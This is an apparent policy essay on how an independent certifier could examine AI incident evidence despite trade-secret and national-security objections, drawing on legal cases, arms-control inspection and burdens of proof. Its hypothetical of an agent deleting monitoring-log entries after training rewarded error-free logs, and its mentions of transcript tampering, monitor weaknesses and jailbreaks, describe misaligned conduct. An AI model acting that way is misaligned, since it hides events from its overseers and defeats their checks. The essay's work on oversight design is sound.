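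A company can't make a competitor forget an idea, and courts may not help much. xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had poached employees and encouraged them to steal source code and other secrets. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the case for the second time in June, because asking new hires about their past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. A developer would have similar trouble proving that an examiner had taken a secret away in memory. But researchers often change employers, so a few examiners under contract may add little to the leakage developers already face.

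Few people are qualified to examine a frontier model, and many of them also work for the developer's rivals. Even an honest examiner could leak a secret by asking a second company, "Have you tried it this way?"

Outside access might also make records less candid. Engineers who expect outsiders to read their messages will talk by phone instead. A developer might also train its models to write more presentable reasoning, which would make the transcripts much less useful as evidence.

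### What the law protects

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), defines a trade secret as information that people in the field don't generally know or have ready access to, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The California and US federal definitions are similar. Under all three, a company can share the information with someone who has promised to keep it secret without losing trade-secret protection, but publication ends that protection.

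Safety information can also count as a trade secret. In the 1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) argued that trade secrets in pesticide applications were mainly formulas and manufacturing processes. Manufacturers sued and won several rulings that the term could also cover health and safety data, which kept the EPA from disclosing much of the evidence behind its decisions. A trigger agreement that simply exempted "trade secrets" from publication could have the same result. The agreement should list the facts that the certifier may always publish, such as what the model did and how often.

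Under one of the directive's exceptions, courts must reject a trade-secret claim against someone who, to protect the public interest, revealed misconduct or illegal activity. This could protect an engineer who went to a certifier, but it gives the certifier no right to demand anything. Open Casebook's *Legal framework* quotes a comparable exception in world trade rules, which require governments to protect companies' submitted test data from disclosure "except where necessary to protect the public".

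Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, subject to the exceptions in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it. A certifier would want to keep its evidence until any appeal was over, so a trigger agreement should set the deletion date after that point.

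In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose business secrets without legal authority. The penalties include dismissal and up to a year in prison. The Freedom of Information Act also lets agencies withhold confidential business information from people who request government records.

A private certifier under contract would generally fall outside both Article 78 and the US criminal law, so the contract must impose its own duty of confidentiality, with serious damages for a breach. If a legislature gives certifiers official status, it could extend the criminal penalties to them, as Congress did in 1978 for contractors who handle pesticide data.

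### When disclosure amounts to a taking of property

The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered whether this covers secrets that a company has to disclose. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data to get its pesticides registered. A 1978 law let the EPA use such data when it reviewed competitors' products, and disclose much of it to the public.

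The Court ruled that trade secrets are property. Whether the government had taken them depended on what it had promised when Monsanto submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised at the time | Would use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing specific about safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Possibly, if Monsanto got no fair compensation |
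| After September 30, 1978 | Only limited confidentiality, set out in the law | No |

A company that knows the terms and submits its data in return for permission to sell can't easily object to them later. The terms must also be rationally related to a legitimate government interest. A law creating an AI certifier should therefore specify, before any developer hands over records, exactly who may see each kind. The certifier should never promise more secrecy than it can deliver.

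The US Supreme Court ruled that the lower court was wrong to bar the EPA from applying the law, because Monsanto could sue the government for compensation. This helps in an emergency because a developer with a good takings claim against a federal law would normally get money afterwards, rather than an order that stops the examination.

The government may not be able to rely on *Monsanto* to defend every disclosure law. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins, an ordinary product, as a special benefit that the government can trade for property. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances. A developer would presumably argue that its model is an ordinary product like raisins, while the government would argue that it is hazardous like a pesticide.

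### xAI's challenge to California

California's AB 2013 is the current test of these arguments in AI. It requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 topics that include the datasets' sources, size and collection dates. xAI argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. It warned that enforcement would "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

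On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too abstract. The company hadn't alleged that its datasets were unique or that its way of cleaning data was distinctive. The day after suing, it had also published a short summary that it said revealed no secrets. Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, note that the judge rejected the takings claim only as xAI had pleaded it, so a more specific version might do better.

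xAI appealed, arguing that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. The appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. The law remains in force in the meantime. The appeal is only about temporary relief, so even a ruling for xAI would not settle whether the law takes its property.

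Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of California, compares the summary AB 2013 requires to an ingredient label and notes that developers don't have to produce datasets or source code. But ingredient lists can be trade secrets too. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette makers' ingredient lists public, because it would have taken their trade secrets. AB 2013 also covers systems released since 2022. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* observes that their developers had no notice of the disclosure duty when they built them, which resembles Monsanto's position with the data it submitted before 1978.

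A certifier would ask for far more detail than California does, but wouldn't publish most of it. If a developer makes a general demand for secrecy, the certifier should give the same answer the judge gave xAI: the developer must say exactly what the secret is and how disclosure would reveal it.

### Showing a certifier is different from publishing

In *Monsanto*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed with the majority about the earliest data. She thought publishing it would be a taking, but that the courts needed more facts to decide whether the EPA's internal use was one. The distinction between publication and internal use is even more important for an AI trigger, because most objections to disclosure are objections to publication.

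If only the certifier reads a training method, competitors don't learn it and it remains a trade secret. This makes it much harder to argue that required disclosure takes the developer's property. That argument hardly arises under a private agreement, because the Constitution's takings clause restricts governments. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

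The risk of a leak remains, as does the problem of examiners who also work for rivals. The worry that engineers will stop writing candidly is nearly as strong as before. An engineer who writes "I think it's lying to the monitor" may fear a forced pause more than a newspaper story, and a pause could follow if the certifier reads the message.

### Safeguards against leaks

US courts face the same problem when competitors sue each other, and they handle it with protective orders. The federal court for northern California publishes a model order for cases involving highly sensitive technology. Under that order, the other side's lawyers and approved experts may read source code only in a locked room, on a computer with no internet connection, and may take away only limited printed excerpts. If someone challenges a secrecy label, the party that applied the label must justify it.

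A certifier under contract cannot punish its examiners the way a judge can punish anyone who violates a protective order, so it needs contractual damages, insurance and an arbitrator who can act quickly.

Showing each secret to as few people as possible also helps. Suppose each examiner has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking a secret worth $200 million, independently of the others. With ten examiners, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9 percent, and the expected loss is about $9.8 million. With three, the chance is about 1.5 percent and the expected loss about $3 million.

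Hurel and colleagues put training metadata (descriptions of the data) and evaluation results in a less sensitive tier than the training data itself. A certifier could start with the metadata and ask for more only if it leaves a relevant question open. The tiers might look like this:

| Material | Who reads it | Where and how |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs, incident tickets, test plans | The whole team | Encrypted copies, with a fixed deletion date |
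| Transcripts with raw reasoning, training metadata, test results | Named examiners | The certifier's machines, disconnected from the internet |
| Reward formulas, training code, training data | Two or three examiners | On site; they leave with written answers to agreed questions |

The examiners' software needs the same care, because giving transcripts to a rival company's commercial AI model would send the secrets to that rival's servers. Running an open-weight model locally, as Hugging Face did, avoids this.

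Barring examiners from competitors' work is more expensive. The EU's AI rules cover an expert's contracts from the previous 12 months, while the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for a drug company in the previous three years, according to Uuk. Uuk also proposes that AI experts not work for model providers for 12 months after an appointment. A year seems about right for a certifier's examiners, because training methods go out of date quickly. The certifier should pay examiners who lose work during that year, or it will attract mainly people no developer wants to hire.

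### Managed access under the chemical weapons treaty

Chemical companies raised many of these objections while governments were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Under the treaty, a member government can request a "challenge inspection" of almost any site in another member country. The inspectors might then enter a factory that holds many trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

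The treaty addresses this objection through managed access, which lets the inspected country negotiate with inspectors over what they may see. The country can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and let only one inspector into a particular room. It can ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random, and can set the testing equipment to report only whether a sample contains chemicals listed in the treaty. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it withheld has nothing to do with the alleged violation.

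The last duty is the best part of the arrangement because a developer must still answer the question behind a request, even when it has a good reason to withhold material. Suppose a certifier wants to know whether training rewarded an agent for avoiding alarms. The developer could hide the full reward code but let an examiner's program search it for every term that depends on monitoring alerts. An examiner could then read any part of the code where the program found one.

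The inspectors' report has to describe how much access they got and whether it was enough. Confidential details go into an appendix that the treaty organization keeps under strict protection. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The US law that implements the treaty also lets companies seek compensation from the government if an inspector's actions take their property. A government that backed an AI certifier could give developers the same right, which would make the takings objection much easier to answer.

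Governments tested these methods in practice inspections, and the treaty organization has made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants under related confidentiality rules. But no government requested a real challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how managed access would work against a country determined to hide something. The process is also slow, taking up to eight days, because the inspected country can keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive at its border and the inspection can then last 84 hours.

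Trade secrets are also harder to hide safely in software than in a factory. Inspectors can see the size of a covered tank and the pipes leading to it, and they know which chemicals they are looking for, but a blacked-out paragraph could contain anything. Someone the developer doesn't control therefore has to read the redacted text.

### A redaction dispute, worked through

In the 2026 inquiry, OpenAI decided what to remove from the investigators' report. For a trigger, a neutral reviewer should make that decision, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser. Both sides should choose the reviewer before any incident. The reviewer should also be separate from the certifier, who may want to publish whatever makes its ruling look strongest.

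Suppose an agent deletes entries from a monitoring log during an internal test. The developer calls this an isolated fault caused by a badly written tool. The examiners repeat the test 500 times with each of three checkpoints from the training run. The early one deletes entries in 1 run, the middle one in 9 and the final one in 31. Training records also show that, on tasks from an unpublished problem generator, the model received a bonus of 0.35 points whenever the log contained no errors, with no check that the log was complete.

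The developer wants to remove all of this from the public finding. For each detail, the reviewer asks whether it is really secret, whether a reader needs it to understand the ruling, and whether a vaguer statement would be enough.

| Detail | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How the problem generator works | Remove | Valuable to rivals; says nothing about whether the fault was isolated |
| The exact bonus, 0.35 | Remove | Readers need to know that there was a bonus, not how large it was |
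| The existence of a bonus for error-free logs | Keep, in general terms | It bears directly on the developer's explanation |
| Deletions at the early and final checkpoints | Keep | Embarrassing, but they don't tell a rival how to train a model |
| Deletions at the middle checkpoint | Remove if the developer insists | The other two already show the increase |

The public finding might then read:

> The final model deleted log entries 31 times in 500 repeat tests, so the deletion was not an isolated fault. An early version did so once. Training rewarded the model for logs without errors but did not check that the logs were complete. The certifier has not established that this reward caused the increase. This version omits the size of the reward, the source of the training tasks and one intermediate result. An independent reviewer has read all three and confirms that they do not change the finding.

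The reviewer can test a redacted draft by giving it to two people who know nothing about the case and asking them whether the fault was isolated. If their answer differs from the certifier's, the redactions have changed the meaning and the reviewer should restore some of the removed text.

The same rule protects a developer that is telling the truth. If the final checkpoint had deleted nothing in 500 runs, the finding should include that result and an estimate that the true deletion rate under those conditions is probably below 0.6 percent.

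Trade-secret objections need not delay the ruling, because the certifier works from the full records and the reviewer deals only with a short public text. Reviewing the evidence itself would take far too long, since 10,000 disputed passages at five minutes each would require more than 800 hours. If the developer appeals against publishing a particular detail, the certifier should publish the rest and leave that detail out until the appeal is over, because it can add the detail later but can't make it secret again once it is published.

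### The costs that remain

Even with every safeguard, an examiner may leak a valuable secret, and the developer may never be able to prove it. Insurance can cover part of the loss. Limiting access to a small team also makes mistakes more likely. If only two people may read the training code and neither knows that type of training well, they may miss the line that explains the incident. The certifier should be able to add a specialist within hours, from a list the developer has already had a chance to challenge.

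Outside scientists can't fully check a finding that omits the training details. They have to trust the reviewer, which is much better than trusting the developer but not as good as seeing the evidence. The certifier could promise to publish the omitted details after two or three years, when most will have lost their commercial value, unless the developer shows that a particular detail is still sensitive.

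The loss of candor is probably the hardest harm to reduce. Aviation has a partial solution. US law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board to release cockpit voice recordings to the public, but lets it publish relevant parts of the transcript. A trigger agreement could similarly keep staff messages out of public findings, except for short paraphrases, and forbid the developer to punish anyone for an honest warning. Some engineers would still choose their words more carefully. The certifier can compensate to some extent by relying more on automatically generated records, which don't become less revealing when outsiders read them, provided the developer doesn't train its models to make their written reasoning more presentable.

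## Answering national-security objections

A developer can agree in advance to show a certifier its trade secrets, but it can't authorize disclosure of the government's secrets. The government may object to an examination even when the developer is willing, and a developer may cite national security to avoid an examination it dislikes. The certifier has to work out which records the objection really covers.

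### Four different objections

People who say that disclosing the evidence would endanger national security may be making any of four objections, each of which is sound for only some of the material.

| Objection | Sound for | Weak for |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence reveals dangerous capabilities | Working attack code, weapon instructions, prompts that get past a model's safeguards | The fact that the model produced them, when, and how often |
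| It exposes security weaknesses | Unfixed software flaws, valid passwords, details of how the developer guards its weights | Flaws that staff have since fixed; the order of events |
| It concerns classified government work | An agency's prompts and tasks; versions of a model trained for the agency | The developer's own tests of its ordinary models |
| It would put weights in foreign hands | Copies of the weights | Fingerprints, test results, supervised queries |

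The first objection depends on whether the evidence would give an attacker anything new. If a freely available model can already write the same attack code, keeping one copy secret achieves little. Instructions for a biological weapon deserve much more caution, because nobody can fix the flaw they exploit.

Security weaknesses usually justify secrecy only temporarily. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and a certifier could set a similar deadline.

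The objection about classified work is the easiest to abuse. A developer with a military contract could run an embarrassing test on the machines it uses for classified work and then call all the logs classified. The trigger agreement should require the developer to list, before any incident, which systems do classified work, without describing the work.

The objection about weights is sound if examiners would receive a copy, because an adversary who obtained it could run the model without restrictions, as Just Security notes. The objection doesn't apply to examiners who watch a test on the developer's premises, since they never get a copy.

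### Classification and the state secrets privilege

Classification restricts information to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. Under President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. A developer's own transcripts normally don't qualify, however sensitive they are. The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment.

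The Atomic Energy Act is broader because it restricts information about nuclear weapon design no matter who produced it. It could therefore cover a private transcript in which a model designs part of a warhead.

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosure could reasonably endanger national security. Only the government can claim it, and the head of the department concerned must do so formally after personally considering the matter. The case then continues without the evidence, or ends if it can't.

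A private certifier isn't a court, so the privilege wouldn't bind it directly. But if the certifier sued a developer for access, the government could join the case and have the most important records excluded.

The privilege can cover facts that are widely known. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government stop two former CIA contractors from testifying about a secret prison in Poland, although the European Court of Human Rights had already found that it existed. The Supreme Court reasoned that the contractors' testimony would amount to official confirmation. The government could use the same argument to block testimony from engineers who work on an AI developer's classified projects.

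### The accident report in *Reynolds*

The Supreme Court set out the modern form of the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948, an Air Force B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed in Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three of them, all civilian engineers, sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of three surviving crew members. The Air Force replied that it couldn't release the report without harming national security. The trial judge offered to read the documents in private. When the government refused, he ruled for the widows.

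The Supreme Court reversed the ruling six to three. It held that a judge should not insist on reading documents if the circumstances already show a reasonable danger that they contain military secrets. The secret equipment on board was enough to show this, and the Air Force had offered to let the widows' lawyers question the surviving crew. No judge who ruled on the case had read the report. The widows settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of what the trial judge had awarded.

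In 2000, a daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report online. It described an engine fire, crew mistakes, and the Air Force's failure to install heat shields that its own orders required. It contained almost nothing about the secret equipment, and critics concluded that the Air Force had been hiding negligence.

The families asked the courts to reopen the case, alleging fraud. The Supreme Court declined in 2003, and a federal appeals court rejected a new lawsuit in 2005. The appeals court reasoned that the Air Force's claim was not clearly false, because the Air Force might have meant to protect details of the B-29 itself, and the report did contain some of those. The Supreme Court let that decision stand in 2006.

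The report could have contained a few sensitive details about the bomber and also shown negligence. A neutral reader could have removed those details and kept the passage about the heat shields. A certifier should therefore never accept an official's description of a record instead of having someone independent read it.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In *Reynolds* the government was the defendant, so it had an obvious reason to want secrecy. Its interests in AI are broader, because it buys models, wants early access to the best ones, and investigates their developers.

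On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

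Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards. Amazon researchers had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The administration had a reasonable case for acting quickly, because the model was already widely available and officials may have had intelligence about an attacker that they couldn't reveal.

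Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was trivial. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. On June 26, the government let selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to both models on July 1. By then the company had added a filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to provide dedicated staff and computing power for research.

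Critics doubted that security was the whole explanation. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but was treated very differently. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were using the law to hurt a company they disliked. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions another possible cause, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission.

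The legal basis is also in doubt. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Commerce for its evidence and criteria, and whether unrestricted models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They offered to meet in a classified setting if necessary.

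Anthropic wasn't neutral either. It was losing business and preparing to sell shares to the public, and it ran the tests that made the jailbreak look harmless. An independent certifier could have run Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 and on several weaker models, probably within days. It would have needed no classified material, because a private company had written the report. The comparison would have shown whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere, though it couldn't have revealed the officials' motives.

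### The unpublished testing framework

An executive order of June 2 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The administration finished the framework around August 1. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details.

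Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on September 1 for records on the White House's AI pre-release review framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. The framework itself takes up seven of those pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

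The government argues that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security. It also cites laws that protect shared cybersecurity information, confidential business information and internal advice. This case is partly convincing. Twenty-eight of the records identify "trusted partners" that may use a model before its release, and hackers would learn from such a list which companies to attack. Published thresholds could also help a developer keep a model just below them.

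It is harder to believe that the government couldn't safely release even one sentence of the framework. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before and hasn't earned blind trust. Without the text, nobody outside the process can check whether officials treat companies equally. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts the classified US threshold with the European Union's published powers to demand access.

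A trigger agreement should set its own threshold, such as a score on a named test. If it relied on the government's secret definition of a covered model, the public could never check whether the trigger applied.

### Whether foreign examiners may see US-held weights

Foreign governments are more likely to accept a ruling if their own nationals helped examine the model. But under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, a "deemed export." Permanent US residents are exempt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that access to the weights is probably covered, but finds it a considerable stretch to treat ordinary questions to a model the same way, since the user never sees the weights.

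As of early December 2026, no published export category appears to cover model weights as such. The Biden administration created one in January 2025 for the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025. The Commerce Department's June 30 letter ended the special license requirement for Fable and Mythos, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

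A British or Norwegian examiner could probably inspect most US-held weights without a license. An examiner from China would face more obstacles, because general rules still restrict exports to blacklisted organizations and military-intelligence users. Foreign examiners would normally have no access to a model version trained on classified data.

This could change overnight, because Commerce can notify a company by private letter that it now needs a license, as it did in June, and outsiders may never learn of the letter. The company will probably comply before contesting the requirement, as Anthropic did. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is also unclear whether the unpublished framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

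The developer should obtain written permission for named foreign examiners before any incident. Supervised access also reduces the risk, because American staff can handle the weights while the foreign examiners watch.

Under the export rules, storing a properly encrypted file in most foreign countries doesn't count as exporting its contents, which makes escrow abroad easier. But giving a foreigner the key can count as an export. If the key were divided and foreign holders together had enough pieces to open the deposit, they might need the same permission as someone who received the weights.

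### Cleared examiners and special advocates

The most direct way to handle secret evidence is to use examiners with security clearances, who can read everything relevant. A top-secret clearance often takes many months to get, so examiners need to have it before an incident.

The government can withdraw the security clearances it grants, and US courts rarely interfere. In April 2025, President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had defended the integrity of the 2020 election. Trump also ordered agencies to suspend clearances held by people at Krebs's employer, the security company SentinelOne. An examiner who fears similar treatment may hesitate to find in favor of a company the president dislikes. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) made the related objection that reviews by intelligence officials and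 industry executives would not be independent. A faction that distrusts the government would probably reject the finding of an examiner with a clearance unless the faction had helped choose the examiner.

Special advocates address this distrust more directly. Britain introduced them in 1997 for immigration cases that rest on secret intelligence. A special advocate is a lawyer with a security clearance who reads the secret evidence and argues for the person who can't see it. After reading it, the advocate generally needs permission to discuss the case with that person. Without it, the advocate can't ask the client for an alibi, which makes a false allegation hard to answer. In 2009, Britain's highest court ruled that people under government control orders must be told enough of the case against them to give their advocate useful instructions.

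A trigger could use two advocates, one for the developer and one for any faction that suspects a cover-up. In June, Anthropic's advocate could have asked to see any secret intelligence behind the order and checked whether officials had tested other companies' models. That faction still wouldn't see the evidence, but its advocate would have looked for flaws in it. The faction should be able to choose its advocate from a list of people who already have security clearance.

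### Secret annexes and joint panels

A certifier can also publish its finding and put the sensitive evidence in a secret annex. This is quick, but readers have to trust the certifier's account of the annex, and secrecy encourages rumors. In 2003, Congress published its inquiry into the September 11 attacks without 28 pages on possible Saudi support for the hijackers. The public speculated about those pages until 2016, when the government released most of them. They consisted largely of unverified leads.

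The certifier can make an annex more credible by publishing the annex's cryptographic fingerprint and a release date, so that nobody can rewrite it undetected. The special advocates should also state publicly whether the finding matches the annex. A faction that trusted its advocate might accept that statement, but one without an advocate would have little reason to.

Another option is a panel of rival states. Argentina and Brazil have had a similar arrangement for nuclear materials since the early 1990s, with a joint agency through which inspectors from each country check the other's plants. Each side would want to expose cheating by the other, so a clean report is hard to dismiss.

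A panel of allies is less persuasive. After a South Korean warship sank in 2010, investigators from South Korea, the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden blamed a North Korean torpedo. China declined to endorse the finding, and Russia sent its own experts and never publicly supported it.

If the developer is American, a panel with Chinese members would be the most convincing abroad and the hardest for Washington to permit. Its members might also refuse to agree if a deadlock suited their governments. Campaigners who distrust both governments might suspect a deal between them, though they would find it harder to explain why China would help hide an American failure. The panel would be easier to permit if its members never had to see the secret evidence.

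### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades. In 2007, Britain and Norway began studying how a country without nuclear weapons could help confirm that another country had dismantled a warhead. A warhead's radiation reveals details of its design, which Britain could not lawfully share with Norway.

The two countries built an information barrier, a sealed device that measures radiation, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light. In a 2009 exercise, they swapped roles so that Norway played the nuclear power, and they used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. They later developed a version to check whether a container held weapons-grade plutonium.

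The warhead's owner needs to know that the measuring device won't leak secrets, while the inspectors need to know that its green light depends on the measurement. Whoever was last alone with the device could have altered it. Once it has measured a warhead, the inspectors can't take it away to check, because it may still hold secret data. Britain and Norway never fully solved this problem.

Choosing devices at random helps. Suppose the owner supplies ten identical devices, and the inspectors pick one for the measurement and take three others apart. An owner who rigs two devices has a 2/10 chance that the inspectors measure with a rigged one. The other rigged device then has a 6/9 chance of escaping inspection. Cheating therefore succeeds undetected with probability

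2/10 × 6/9 = 0.133.

The owner has the best chance with two rigged devices, but the inspectors then have a 53 percent chance of finding at least one. These figures assume that inspectors recognize a rigged device when they take it apart, which is doubtful with modern chips. Researchers at Princeton therefore built an information barrier using a processor designed in 1975, which is simple enough to examine closely and dates from a time when nobody had a reason to sabotage it for this purpose.

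A sealed test of an AI model could work similarly, showing only whether the weights with a registered fingerprint failed an agreed test. Secure enclaves aim to do this, but they also don't settle whose hardware to trust. A 1975 processor has a few thousand transistors, compared with tens of billions in a modern AI chip, so it can't run a frontier model. An old chip could compare the final score with the threshold and operate the light, but a rigged AI chip could still send it a false score.

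A faction that distrusts the government might accept the result if its own engineers helped design the test and chose the machines at random. It wouldn't have to believe any official's account of secret evidence. But the light shows only the answer to a question both sides agreed on beforehand. It doesn't show why an incident happened or reveal records that someone left out.

The hardest case is an incident inside a classified project, where the government is the developer's customer, controls many of the records and decides who may read them. A sealed test could still check the model, but the transcripts and logs would remain secret. A faction that distrusted the government would probably believe a finding based on those records only if it went against the government's interests.

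## Ruling when evidence is withheld, late or doubtful

A certifier will sometimes have to rule by its deadline without the record that would settle the case. The developer may have refused to supply it, a log may have failed, or two records may contradict each other. If a missing record always meant no pause, a developer could avoid any trigger by supplying nothing.

### Three possible rulings

The certifier can rule that the trigger has been met, that it hasn't been met, or that there is too little evidence to decide. The agreement should specify the consequences of each ruling. When there is too little evidence, the consequences should depend on why it is missing.

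| Ruling | Grounds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The evidence reaches the agreed standard of proof | The fixed response begins |
| Not met | Records that would have shown the event are available and don't show it | Any temporary restriction ends; new evidence can reopen the case |
| Cannot be determined: the developer withheld or destroyed a record it had promised to keep | The record could have decided the case | The response begins, and stops if the developer supplies the record and it clears the model |
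| Cannot be determined: the developer is not at fault | For example, a log failed or a government forbade disclosure | No finding against the developer; limits on the suspected model for up to 30 days while the certifier tests it |
| Cannot be determined: the accuser withheld the evidence | The accusation depends on it | No response |

A ruling of "not met" needs more support than the absence of alarms. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses.

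A certifier can sometimes judge doubtful evidence by what it would expect to find if the evidence had been altered. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that OpenAI's agents had altered transcripts without leaving any trace, because agents learning to tamper perfectly would probably have left some half-successful attempts, not just the small tests the investigators found. This argument is reasonable but weaker for July 19, because the investigators had no transcripts from that day.

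When a trigger depends on a model's motives, the ruling will often be "cannot be determined." *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone doesn't prove a model has bad aims, and that researchers who examined worrying behavior closely have mostly found benign explanations. A trigger defined by conduct, such as contact with a forbidden address, avoids much of this difficulty.

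Outside reviewers already reach conclusions that fit neither "met" nor "not met." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If crossing that threshold had been a trigger for a pause, no one could have determined from this finding whether a pause was required.

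### Burden and standard of proof

The standard of proof is how sure the certifier must be. US civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Some serious civil matters, such as ending a parent's rights, require "clear and convincing" evidence, often taken to mean roughly 75 percent certainty. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A trigger agreement can set its own standard, using the formula from the first section to compare the harm of the two possible errors.

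The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence falls short of that standard. The developer has an incentive to supply as little evidence as possible if the accuser carries the whole burden. But if the developer carries it, it must prove that none of its thousands of agents ever did what the accuser alleges, which even an innocent company may be unable to do.

US employment law divides the burden because the employer usually holds the evidence. Under *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), a worker who alleges discrimination must first make a basic case. The employer must then give a lawful reason for its decision, and the worker must persuade the court that the reason is false.

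A trigger could work similarly. The accuser would first offer specific evidence, such as a victim's log or a named witness. The developer would then have to supply the records listed in the agreement. If it supplied all of them, the accuser would still have to persuade the certifier.

### A temporary restriction while evidence arrives

The certifier needs a way to limit the danger before it can make a final ruling. Suppose that a 90-day pause would cost $900 million if the alarm were false, and that missing a real event would cost $2.1 billion. The pause is then worthwhile if the probability of a real event exceeds 900 / (900 + 2,100), or 30 percent. A five-day restriction might cost $50 million and prevent $450 million of harm if the event were real. Its threshold is 50 / (50 + 450), or 10 percent, so the certifier could impose it on much weaker evidence.

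During those five days, the developer would stop running the suspected model, except for tests the certifier approved, and would delete nothing. Staff should copy the memory of the affected machines before shutting them down, because a shutdown erases it. The restriction should end automatically, with one extension if the developer is late with its records. Otherwise, a certifier could keep renewing the restriction and never have to justify a ruling.

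In July 2026, members of Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would give federal authorities the broader power to halt AI models (Reuters, 2026).

### When a certifier may assume the worst

In *Armory v. Delamirie*, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith refused to return them. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. Lawyers call this an adverse inference.

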